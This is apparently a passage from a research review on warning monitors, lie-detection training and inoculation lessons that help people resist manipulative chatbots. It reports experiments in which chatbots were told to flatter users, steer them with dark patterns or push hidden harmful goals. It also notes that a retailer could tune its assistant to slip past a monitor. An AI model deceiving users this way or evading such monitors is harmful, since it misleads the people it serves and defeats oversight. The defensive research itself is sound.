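The effect of a warning given before a conversation can fade, but a just-in-time warning appears beside the reply that prompted it. A separate program classifies each reply as it arrives and alerts the user if it finds signs of manipulation. In truth-default theory, a warning from a third party can trigger suspicion. The program provides this trigger, which a private chat otherwise lacks.

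A retailer could build such a monitor into its shopping assistant, but then the company that wrote the hidden instruction would also decide when to warn customers about it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues therefore favour an independent monitor, such as a browser extension. It would have to read the whole conversation, and in a survey they cite, 82 per cent of people considered their chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. A dishonest operator could also use the monitor to find out which users are easiest to steer. The researchers want monitors to run on the user's device, although their prototype sent conversations to a server they controlled.

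### A dog that barks at dark patterns

The prototype, AI Watchdog, is an animated dog that sits beside the chat window. The researchers tested it with 150 Americans, who each planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. They instructed the chatbot to use one of the five dark patterns from the DarkBench test in ten of its 28 replies. For example, it complimented the user's judgement before making a suggestion. It also described one hotel warmly in several sentences and a cheaper, better-rated one in a single flat sentence.

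When a classifier based on Meta's Llama 3.3 detected a dark pattern, the dog barked and a message named the suspected pattern and asked the user to reconsider the exchange. One group could dismiss the message, while another had to type a response before continuing. Two other groups saw no alerts but read a briefing on dark patterns beforehand, and one of these also had to write an example. A control group had no help.

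After each dark pattern, participants made a choice, usually whether to accept the chatbot's suggestion. They could also flag any reply they thought contained a dark pattern.

| Group (30 people each) | Choices that followed the chatbot's steering | Dark patterns flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% | 10.7% |
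| Warning they could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Warning that required a written response | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the dismissable warning significantly reduced compliance, though both briefings came close to doing so. The two kinds of warning did not differ significantly. The experiment is good evidence that a simple warning works better than nothing, but weak evidence that it works better than the alternatives.

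The choice of hotel shows the warnings' effect most clearly. Half of the control group (15 people) chose the more expensive, lower-rated hotel, compared with 13 per cent (4 people) of those who saw dismissable warnings. Other choices are harder to interpret, because a suggestion that follows a compliment may still be a good one. The experiment also had no group with a neutral chatbot, so the 71.7 per cent includes people who would have accepted the same suggestions without steering.

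The results also don't show whether the warnings improved discernment. Participants made choices after neutral replies too, but the paper reports compliance only for steered replies. The warnings may have made people decline suggestions of every kind.

### Showing the tactic and the hidden goal

DISARM, the interface that Smith and colleagues built, gives users much more information. The researchers tested it with 488 Americans who asked a chatbot for advice on a topic such as managing money. The chatbot ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and had a hidden, harmful goal, such as pushing the user towards high-risk investments.

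After the chatbot's third reply, participants using DISARM saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, followed by a short tutorial. From then on, a tag under each manipulative reply identified the pressure it used as emotional, cognitive or social. Participants could click on a reply to see the relevant phrase highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and the hidden incentive behind it. They could also open a summary at any time to see how many replies had used such tactics.

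With DISARM, participants' beliefs moved an average of 3.3 points out of 100 towards the chatbot's goal, 78 per cent less than the 15.3 points without it. Participants with DISARM also trusted the chatbot's intentions less (3.51 out of 7, compared with 5.02) and thought its advice was more biased (5.55, compared with 4.30).

But DISARM did not detect any of this manipulation. The interface displayed the tactic and incentive that the chatbot had planned before writing each reply. An outside monitor would have to infer them from the text. Smith and colleagues tried this first, and two of them labelled 100 replies by hand. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored between 0.35 and 0.49 with each other, and a language model scored no more than 0.11 with them. The 78 per cent figure therefore shows what accurate disclosure might achieve, not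 what existing monitors can do.

DISARM is more like an intent disclosure given in parts over the conversation than like AI Watchdog. That may partly explain why its effect looks so much larger, though beliefs and choices are different measures. Its participants may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find, because the interface told them they were being manipulated and they rated their beliefs soon afterwards.

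Smith and colleagues did not test an honest chatbot either. Someone who read the first notice and then ignored everything the chatbot wrote would have been protected in this experiment, but would have learned nothing from an honest chatbot. Slight evidence suggests that the suspicion spread to AI assistants in general. By the end of the study, after the researchers had revealed the hidden goal to everyone, belief that such assistants have users' best interests in mind had fallen further among people who had used DISARM than among those who had not.

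### Resisting without recognising

AI Watchdog changed people's choices without making them more likely to report manipulation. Eighty per cent of participants flagged no dark patterns, and the median number flagged was zero in every group. The groups also gave similar ratings afterwards for the presence of dark patterns, averaging between 3.1 and 3.6 on a 7-point scale.

The low flagging rates may partly reflect the effort of clicking the flag, which gained participants nothing. Someone whose dog had just barked at a reply also had little reason to report it again. These reasons can't explain the ratings afterwards, which took no extra effort.

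Another explanation is that the warnings were enough to pass Levine's threshold for suspicion but not his higher threshold for judging a speaker deceptive. A bark might have led someone to compare the two hotels' ratings, which were a click away, and pick the better hotel without deciding whether the chatbot had manipulated them or just given a poor recommendation. If this is right, a warning can work by sending people to better evidence, and it should help less when no such evidence is available. The researchers did not record whether participants checked the ratings, so this explanation is untested.

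People can also recognise manipulation and still go along with it. Participants flagged the chatbot's claims to have human memories or feelings more often than any other pattern (14 per cent of the time), yet they followed 73.3 per cent of the suggestions that came with those claims.

Both recognition and resistance rose with DISARM, as expected of an interface that explains the manipulation. But when Smith and colleagues classified all 1,927 messages from people who had the interface, only 4.6 per cent challenged the chatbot's motives, while 28.4 per cent disputed what it had written and 40.5 per cent showed no resistance. The last figure is less surprising given that people sent roughly three of their eight messages before the first notice appeared. People who resisted less tended to change their beliefs more, but those who are easy to persuade may also be less inclined to argue.

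The experiment required at least seven messages, so participants who discovered that an adviser was manipulative could not do the most obvious thing and leave. Smith and colleagues worry that an interface like theirs could become a "protective honeypot" by reassuring people that it is safe to continue. A customer who learns that a shopping assistant is pushing expensive laptops might find a link to an independent review more useful than help with arguing.

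### Making people stop and think

Poonsiriwong and colleagues had expected the warning that required a written response to work best. They based it on cognitive forcing, a technique that interrupts people before they accept advice automatically. For example, a program might withhold an AI's recommendation until the user has committed to an answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that cognitive forcing reduced overreliance more reliably than explanations did in tasks where people made one decision at a time.

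AI Watchdog changed the order of events by making users respond after they had read the chatbot's pitch for the hotel, so they did not form an independent opinion first. Someone who is drawn to the hotel may use their response to justify choosing it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that writing may also have distracted users from the chatbot's reply, though they did not measure attention.

Participants in the two warning groups also received about 13 alerts each over 28 replies in half an hour, which is very different from being asked to think carefully about one decision. About four of the alerts concerned replies with no scripted dark pattern. The program accepted any text as a response to an alert, so people could type a word or two to get back to their task.

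Cognitive forcing has also failed in simpler settings. In a study of 373 people cited by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, three versions of the technique did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on assessments of the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. Other research suggests gentler methods. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people judged the logic of arguments better when an AI phrased its feedback as a question than when it gave an explanation. In a brain-imaging study, people were much less likely to disregard a security warning if it appeared when it did not interfere with their task. A monitor could apply both findings by waiting until the user is about to choose a laptop and then asking what the assistant has told them about the alternatives.

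### Whether an AI can judge honesty for the user

Besides naming tactics, a monitor could tell users whether a reply is honest. Most research on whether language models can judge honesty has tested them on statements by people. *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* (Markowitz and Hancock, 2024) collected nearly 1,000 judgements from people and models. The people called 59 to 64 per cent of messages honest, depending on the instructions, and were right 50 to 53 per cent of the time. The models called 67 to 99 per cent honest, and a monitor at the top of that range would almost never alert users. GPT-4 also did not raise the possibility of deception unless asked, much like a person in the truth-default state.

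Later models vary more. In *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025) gave eight models 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake. Among the six models they compared directly, "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, called 59 per cent of reviews honest on average, compared with 71 per cent for the others. The reasoning models' truth bias was about the same as Markowitz and Hancock found in people. But DeepSeek's reasoning model was more truth-biased than its ordinary model, calling 79 per cent of reviews honest compared with 55 per cent.

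OpenAI's o3 had the strongest result. When told that each review might be deceptive, it correctly identified 75 per cent of the fakes and 74 per cent of the genuine reviews, a d′ of about 1.3, compared with an average of 0.24 for people in laboratory studies. But the reviews come from a public dataset published in 2011, so the model's training data may have included some of them.

Instructions can change how suspicious a model is without making it better at telling lies from truth. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026), four models judged 700 statements, including courtroom testimony and interviews with students who denied cheating. The researchers gave the models the principles of seven theories of deception, one theory at a time. In half of the tests, the models could also consult passages from each theory's main publications, which made no difference to accuracy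 (54.5 per cent with the passages and 54.6 without).

The choice of theory had little effect on accuracy, which ranged from 50.9 to 58.8 per cent, but a large effect on response bias. Models guided by truth-default theory classified 88.1 per cent of statements as honest, compared with 32.2 per cent for models guided by the "verifiability approach", which holds that honest people offer details that others could check. Levine developed one of the seven theories but took no part in preparing the models or analysing the results.

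Asking a model to play an expert did not help either. An earlier study by the same two researchers had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash judge videos in roles that included an FBI agent and an undergraduate, and the roles made no meaningful difference. The type of statement mattered more, as the model was biased towards believing people's descriptions of their friends but towards disbelieving what they said in interviews about cheating.

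These results may not apply to misleading chatbots, because a monitor that reads a chatbot's replies has evidence that a reader of one hotel review lacks. It could compare how the chatbot describes rival products, or check whether its recommendations always favour the same brand. Simple clues in the wording may also help, as they did for Candussio and colleagues' statistical model.

AI Watchdog's classifier had an unusually easy task. Its instructions defined brand bias partly as giving several sentences to one option and one sentence to the other, and the chatbot was scripted to do exactly that. DISARM's manipulation was subtler, and the language model's labels hardly matched the researchers' own. A retailer that knew how a monitor worked could also tell its assistant to give every laptop the same number of sentences.

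### What people do with a verdict

Even an accurate verdict helps only if people use it well. In Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, 373 people rated whether written accounts of events such as car accidents were true. Each account came with a verdict and a confidence level from a fictitious AI. The researchers told some participants that the AI was right 89 per cent of the time, and made its verdicts match that figure. For others, the AI was right 54 per cent of the time.

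People's judgments differed more from the AI's verdicts of "deceptive" than from its verdicts of "truthful", and differed most from its confident accusations. Loconte and colleagues suggest this is because people dislike accusing others and overrate their own ability to detect lies. The measure also contributes, because someone who always leaned towards "truthful", whatever the AI's verdict, would end up furthest from its most confident accusations. The finding may therefore reflect ordinary truth bias more than a particular dislike of confident verdicts.

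Participants paid some attention to the AI, but not enough. The better AI had a 0.90 chance of rating a randomly chosen true account as more honest than a randomly chosen lie, while people who had its help scored 0.76 on the same measure. With the worse AI, people scored 0.57, not significantly better than the AI's own 0.54.

Whether people asked for the verdict also matters. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, Von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) paid 2,040 people for correctly judging a stranger's statement about weekend plans. The participants knew that half of all the statements were false, but those judging without help called only 19 per cent of statements lies. Another group could buy an algorithm's verdict for five pence, and the 31 per cent who did called 58 per cent of statements lies.

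The buyers were not simply more suspicious people. In a third group, the researchers refused every request for a verdict, and people who had asked made accusations only slightly more often than those who had not (28 compared with 21 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance). Buyers accepted 85 per cent of the algorithm's "lie" verdicts, while people who received verdicts without asking accepted 40 per cent. The buyers' trust was partly misplaced, because the algorithm caught 81 per cent of lies but correctly classified only 53 per cent of true statements, calling the rest lies.

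People also find it hard to tell whether a monitor is any good. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) used transcripts of a 1950s American game show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person. Participants guessed which contestant was telling the truth, then saw an AI's guess and could switch to it. The researchers selected the AI's guesses so that 20, 40 or 60 per cent were right. Random guesses would be right a third of the time.

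When participants didn't know the AI's accuracy, they switched to its answer in 22 to 25 per cent of cases, however accurate it was. On average they expected it to be right about 60 per cent of the time. The worst AI therefore made their final answers significantly less accurate than their first guesses. When the researchers disclosed that AI's accuracy, people switched in only 14 per cent of cases and the harm disappeared. The best AI improved people's answers whether or not they knew its accuracy.

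All three experiments concerned lies told by people. Accusing a stranger of lying can hurt them, and in von Schenk and colleagues' experiment it could cost the writer a bonus. Nobody suffers in the same way when a user doubts a chatbot, so users may accept a monitor's warnings more readily. That would help if the monitor is accurate, but it would also make false alarms more harmful.

### False alarms

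Even if a monitor performs well in an experiment, most of its alerts may be false in ordinary use, where misleading replies are probably rarer. AI Watchdog's classifier ran in the background for all five groups, though only two saw its alerts. Measured against the script, it detected 87.3 per cent of the dark patterns but also flagged 24.6 per cent of the other replies, which were meant to be neutral. The script is an imperfect standard, but two human coders each found a dark pattern in only 2 per cent of the neutral replies they checked, so most of the alerts on those replies were probably false.

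If the classifier kept the same error rates on 1,000 replies from other chatbots, the usefulness of its verdicts would depend on how many of those replies were deceptive, as it does when a person judges lies.

| Share of replies that are manipulative | Correct alerts | False alarms | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36%, as in the experiment | 312 | 158 | 66% |
| 5% | 44 | 234 | 16% |
| 2% | 17 | 241 | 7% |

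If one reply in 20 were manipulative, five out of six alerts would be false. Users might start to dismiss every alert or distrust honest replies. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment with a different monitor, in which mistaken alerts steered people away from accurate information.

The classifier would still be informative. At a base rate of 5 per cent, a reply with an alert would have a 16 per cent chance of being manipulative, compared with less than 1 per cent for a reply without one. An alert would therefore be a good reason to check a claim before spending money, but would not be enough to conclude that the chatbot is dishonest. So AI Watchdog's message, which only prompts people to reconsider, suits an error-prone classifier better than DISARM's confident labels would.

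Developers can reduce false alarms by making a monitor less sensitive, but it will then miss more real cases. For half of its alerts to be correct at a base rate of 5 per cent, the classifier would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 24.6 to 4.6 per cent while still catching 87.3 per cent of dark patterns. One of the other models that Poonsiriwong and colleagues considered came close to that rate in a preliminary test, with false alarms on three of 60 neutral replies, but it missed 15 of the 30 dark patterns.

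## Training people to be suspicious of the right things

A monitor can help only while it is running, but people who learn when to be suspicious could use that skill with any chatbot. For Levine, the key is "being selectively suspicious or distrustful in the right situations". Psychologists have been trying to teach people to detect human lies since at least the early 1980s, and newer lessons cover misleading news and AI.

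### Lessons in detecting human lies

*Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2016) pooled 30 experiments that compared trained people with an untrained control group. Training improved accuracy by 0.33 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained person would do better than about 63 per cent of untrained people.

Eleven of the experiments reported accuracy on lies and truths separately. In these, training improved accuracy on lies by 0.42 standard deviations and barely changed accuracy on truths (0.06, not significantly different from zero). If training had only made people more suspicious, they would have misjudged more truths, so on average they seem to have gained some discernment. But the results varied considerably between experiments. Accuracy on truths rose significantly in six and fell significantly in three.

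Much of the disagreement seems to come from what people learned to look for.

| What the training covered | Change in accuracy on lies | Change in accuracy on truths |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of lying (6 experiments) | +0.55 | −0.05 |
| Signs of honesty (4 experiments) | +0.25 | +0.78 |

Because most everyday messages are honest, training in signs of honesty should improve overall accuracy more than training in signs of lying. However, all four courses in signs of honesty taught people to analyse the content of a statement, so the focus on content may matter more than the focus on honesty. Across all 30 experiments, training in verbal content improved accuracy by 0.65 standard deviations, compared with 0.28 for training in body language and tone of voice. Lessons of 20 minutes or less had no detectable effect. Gains were also larger in published experiments than in unpublished ones (0.37 compared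 with 0.20), so the true benefit may be smaller than the average suggests.

Some of the benefit of training may come from paying more attention. In one of Levine's experiments, people who learned made-up signs of lying did considerably better at detecting lies than people with no training, although such bogus training had no reliable effect across five studies. In *A test of the micro-expressions training tool*, Jordan, Brimbal and colleagues tested training in recognising the fleeting facial expressions that supposedly betray hidden feelings. They gave 90 participants this training, bogus training or none, and found no advantage for the real training.

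A chatbot has no face to read, and even the more useful verbal signs may not work on one. People telling the truth tend to include more detail than liars and to admit more often that they have forgotten something. But a language model can produce detail on request, and the lying agent in Candussio and colleagues' detective game hedged more than the honest one.

### Questions that draw out evidence

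Levine (2022), in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, advises ignoring cues and demeanour altogether. Some honest people cannot give a detailed account. Levine, for example, has no visual memory, so he cannot give visual details of events he saw. He recommends investigating before an interview, asking questions whose answers can be checked, and revising the judgement as new facts emerge.

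People who use these methods do much better than the usual 54 per cent. With background knowledge, or "content in context", accuracy reached 75 per cent. *Expertise in Deception Detection Involves Actively Prompting Diagnostic Information* (Levine, Clare and colleagues, 2014) reported that an expert questioner judged all 33 interviews correctly. The 136 students who watched the recordings were right 79.1 per cent of the time, so the questions had brought out evidence that other people could use.

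In six experiments reported in *Diagnostic Utility*, Levine, Blair and Clare found that subtle differences in questioning moved people's accuracy at telling lies from truth well above or below chance. Good questions raised it above 70 per cent for both students and experienced judges. A question is useful when honest and dishonest people are likely to answer it differently, but it can do harm if it makes honest people sound evasive.

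Chatbot users can borrow parts of this approach. The most direct is to check an outside source, which would expose an invented reference or a false claim about a laptop's battery life. To catch selective emphasis, a customer would need an independent comparison of several laptops.

A user can also ask the same question in a new session, without revealing which answer they hope for. This gives a sycophantic chatbot less to agree with and may expose invented details, but it won't expose hidden instructions, which apply in every session. A chatbot from a company with no stake in the sale would be a better check.

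Asking a chatbot for the strongest case against its answer may reveal facts it omitted. However, chatbots can argue persuasively against true claims as well as false ones, so a user who accepts the counterargument without checking it may doubt good advice. The counterargument is more useful as a list of points to look up.

These suggestions follow from what is known about human lies and how chatbots mislead. Researchers still need to test whether people who learn them catch more misleading answers without rejecting more honest ones.

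### How inoculation works

Inoculation prepares people for manipulation before they encounter it. The psychologist William McGuire developed the idea in 1961 by analogy with vaccination, in which a weakened virus prompts the body to defend itself. As *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19* explains, a psychological inoculation often combines a warning that someone may try to mislead the person with an advance refutation of the misleading argument. Many versions also include practice.

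A lesson about shopping assistants might begin with a warning that shops can instruct them to favour certain products. The learner would then read a reply that praises one laptop for five lines and dismisses another in one, with an explanation of what the reply leaves out. Finally, the learner would look for the same tactic in new replies, or write a biased reply themselves. Players of the game *Bad News* similarly produce misinformation using common manipulation techniques.

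In terms of truth-default theory, the opening warning is a trigger whose effect may soon fade. The effect of the practice could last longer, because a tactic that people have learned to recognise might act as a trigger whenever they see it.

### Whether inoculation improves discernment

Early studies of inoculation usually reported how much misinformation people identified but not how much real news they doubted. In 2023, Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham used signal detection theory to reanalyse studies of two inoculation games, as Stafford recounts in *Helping people spot misinformation*. They found that players had become more likely to call any news false but no better at telling real news from false. A separate team reached a similar conclusion in 2024 with data it had collected itself.

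Researchers who favour inoculation replied with a much larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Both games and videos helped people tell reliable from unreliable news without making them more suspicious in general. An earlier meta-analysis of 42 studies, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, had similar results. After inoculation, people found misinformation less credible (by 0.36 standard deviations) and real information more credible (by 0.20), whereas general suspicion would have lowered both.

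Stafford finds the larger analysis persuasive but notes that all its data came from the research group's own experiments. If those experiments shared a flaw, such as false stories with unrealistically obvious signs of manipulation, adding more experiments like them would not remove the flaw. His caution is reasonable, particularly since an independent team found only increased scepticism.

*Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone* (Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues, 2024) shows how such a flaw could matter. In five studies with 7,286 people, the researchers used headlines based on real content, some true and some false, and varied whether each was emotionally manipulative. An inoculation video helped people recognise emotional manipulation but did not help them tell true headlines from false ones. They got better at that only when the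 researchers also prompted them to think about accuracy, and they improved because they believed more of the true content.

Recognising a tactic helps people judge truth only if it appears more often in false messages than in true ones. This is a serious problem with chatbots, because honest ones are also warm, enthusiastic and complimentary. Lessons on tone may be less useful than lessons on omissions and one-sided comparisons, which are closer to what makes an answer misleading.

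The effect of a single lesson also fades. *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer*, a summary by Faunalytics, describes five experiments that followed 11,759 participants over time. Follow-up sessions that refreshed people's memory prolonged the effect. Most of this research concerns headlines, posts and videos, whereas a chatbot can explain away an objection, as Claude did when a quiz taker asked for evidence about Luther's name. The closest test in live conversation is AI Watchdog's, in which neither of two advance briefings significantly reduced how often people followed the chatbot's steering.

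### A short lesson about ChatGPT

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a written lesson on 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. The lesson explained how ChatGPT generates text, what its limitations are and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of its mistakes. A control group read only a general introduction. Students given the lesson read for 4.3 minutes on average, compared with 0.9 minutes in the control group.

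Each student then saw eight maths puzzles, each with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution. Four of the solutions were wrong. For each puzzle, students could accept ChatGPT's answer or choose another.

| Group | Accepted wrong answers | Rejected right answers | Discernment (d′) | Response bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson | 48.7% | 36.8% | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| General introduction | 55.9% | 19.1% | 0.73 | 0.51 |

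The last two columns are calculated from the group averages, counting a rejected answer as one judged wrong. The lesson nearly doubled how often students rejected right answers, without significantly reducing how often they accepted wrong ones. Students became more suspicious, and they may also have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, though 36 students are too few to be sure of that. The lesson did make them feel better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it.

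Longer lessons may work better than this result suggests, because the students had only a few minutes to read the text. But the text's brevity can't fully explain the result, because Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments in which short texts did reduce reliance on wrong AI advice. In one of them, people also rejected good advice less often. The students may also have found the puzzles hard to check, however alert they were.

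General calls for scepticism have also failed in a very different task. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?* describes experiments in which Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau had people classify images with the help of an AI whose advice got worse over time. Urging people to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it.

### Practice in the classroom

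In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave French pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop. The pupils discussed common faults in a chatbot's answers, then practised judging whether a prompt was good enough and whether the reply met their goal. Two days later, 76 of them and 40 pupils who had not attended solved six science problems with a chatbot. The researchers suggested a prompt for each problem, but half of the prompts lacked important information and so tended to produce incomplete answers.

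Pupils from the workshop accepted 51.5 per cent of the poor prompts, compared with 66.7 per cent in the control group. They accepted the good ones about as often as the control group did (74.4 and 79.2 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance). When they had used a poor prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59.2 per cent of the time, compared with 27.9 per cent in the control group. Their final answers averaged 11.4 out of 20, slightly higher than the control group's 10.3.

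This is the kind of selective doubt that a course should teach, but the evidence that the workshop taught it is not strong. Pupils distinguished good prompts from poor ones better after the workshop (d′ of 0.53 compared with 0.28), but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers assigned whole classes according to their timetables, so the groups may have differed in ability from the start. The chatbot also had no instructions to mislead anyone. The workshop taught pupils to notice an inadequate answer, which could help with omissions, but it did not cover sycophancy or checking facts elsewhere.

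### Resisting persuasion, honest or not

Two newer trials tested whether people resist a chatbot that is trying to persuade them. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) built LLMimic, a tutorial in which people play a language model during its training. They predict the next word, imitate sample answers and then choose between replies to earn a reward. They also see how a model can learn stereotypes and persuasive techniques. A control group watched a video on the history of AI.

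The 274 participants then talked to a chatbot that asked for a donation to Save the Children, tried to get money from them for no particular cause, or recommended hotels and gave priority to some as "Featured". The tutorial reduced the odds of successful persuasion by 42 per cent overall, which was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045).

Unlike most trials of this kind, the experiment included an honest appeal, for a charity, and the tutorial seems to have made people resist that as well. The tutorial group was persuaded less often than the control group in all three situations. Fan and colleagues see a sign in the amounts people gave that the tutorial made them more selective. Among those who agreed to pay, tutorial participants gave more to the charity than the control group did ($71.81 compared with $62.54) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43.18 compared with $60.82).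 But these averages leave out everyone who refused, and the tutorial may have changed who refused, so they are weak evidence that people had learned to doubt the right chatbot.

A much shorter lesson had a larger measured effect. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed people a few sentences explaining that language models can make honest mistakes, but can also be prompted to persuade or manipulate, perhaps by emphasising one side of an issue. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total, people then discussed politics with GPT-4.1 or Grok 4.5, which tried to change their minds. The lesson reduced how much their attitudes changed by 48 per cent (confidence interval 37 to 60).

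In the second experiment, also telling some participants which side the chatbot would argue for made no detectable difference. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had halved a chatbot's influence by showing people its real instructions, but these results suggest that reminding people such instructions can exist may be enough. A reminder would be much easier to give, since it would not depend on honest disclosure from the company. It may work less well for purchases, where people often have no earlier opinion to fall back on.

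Trust in generative AI fell by only 0.8 points out of 100, which could be chance. Orchinik and Rand take this small change as a sign that the lesson was somewhat targeted, but people can keep their general opinion of AI and still discount everything a particular chatbot tells them. Neither experiment compared a misleading chatbot with one giving balanced, accurate information, so the lesson might have halved the influence of an honest chatbot too. The researchers say future work should look for ways to make people more discerning rather than just more sceptical.

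Both trials used live conversations, which makes them more relevant to chatbots than studies of headlines. But people talked to the chatbot in the same session as the lesson, so nobody knows whether they would still have resisted it a month later.

### Learning from being fooled

*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) argues that people need to experience AI failures for themselves, not just have them explained. In his account, learners start out impressed and trusting, then become disillusioned when a chatbot's mistake, such as an invented reference in work they have submitted, has consequences for them. Eventually they learn to decide for each task whether to accept an answer, check it or ask a human expert.

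The proposal draws on decades of research on inoculation, but its own evidence is slight. Komissarov reports informal observations from his courses, where students were uncritical at first, then frustrated, and finally more selective. He had no control group, and students who spend weeks using chatbots might become more selective without any planned failures. He also describes the application of inoculation to AI as untested.

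In *AI just keeps guessing* (2025), children who expected AI to solve a set of visual puzzles reacted with disbelief when it got "easy" ones wrong. They explained its reasoning in more sophisticated ways when they could help the AI than when they only watched it fail. The study was not about deception. Newer models may also solve the same puzzles, so teachers would have to keep finding new examples.

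People also have to discover a failure before they can learn from it. Komissarov cites an analysis by Sharma and colleagues (2026), which looked for signs that Claude was distorting users' beliefs, values or actions in 1.5 million conversations. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases, but users rated conversations with more potential for such harm more highly. People who like a flattering answer are unlikely to see it as a failure, so a teacher would have to show them what was wrong with it. Jones and colleagues' participants similarly needed to see the correct answers before they learned whom to doubt.

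A game like Candussio and colleagues' could provide that practice safely, because it reveals the liar at the end of each round. To teach discernment, it would need honest agents, which it already has, and outside evidence that players could consult. It would also need to vary how the agents deceive. Someone fooled by an invented reference may learn to check every reference, but still not notice when a shopping assistant steers them toward a particular laptop using only true statements.
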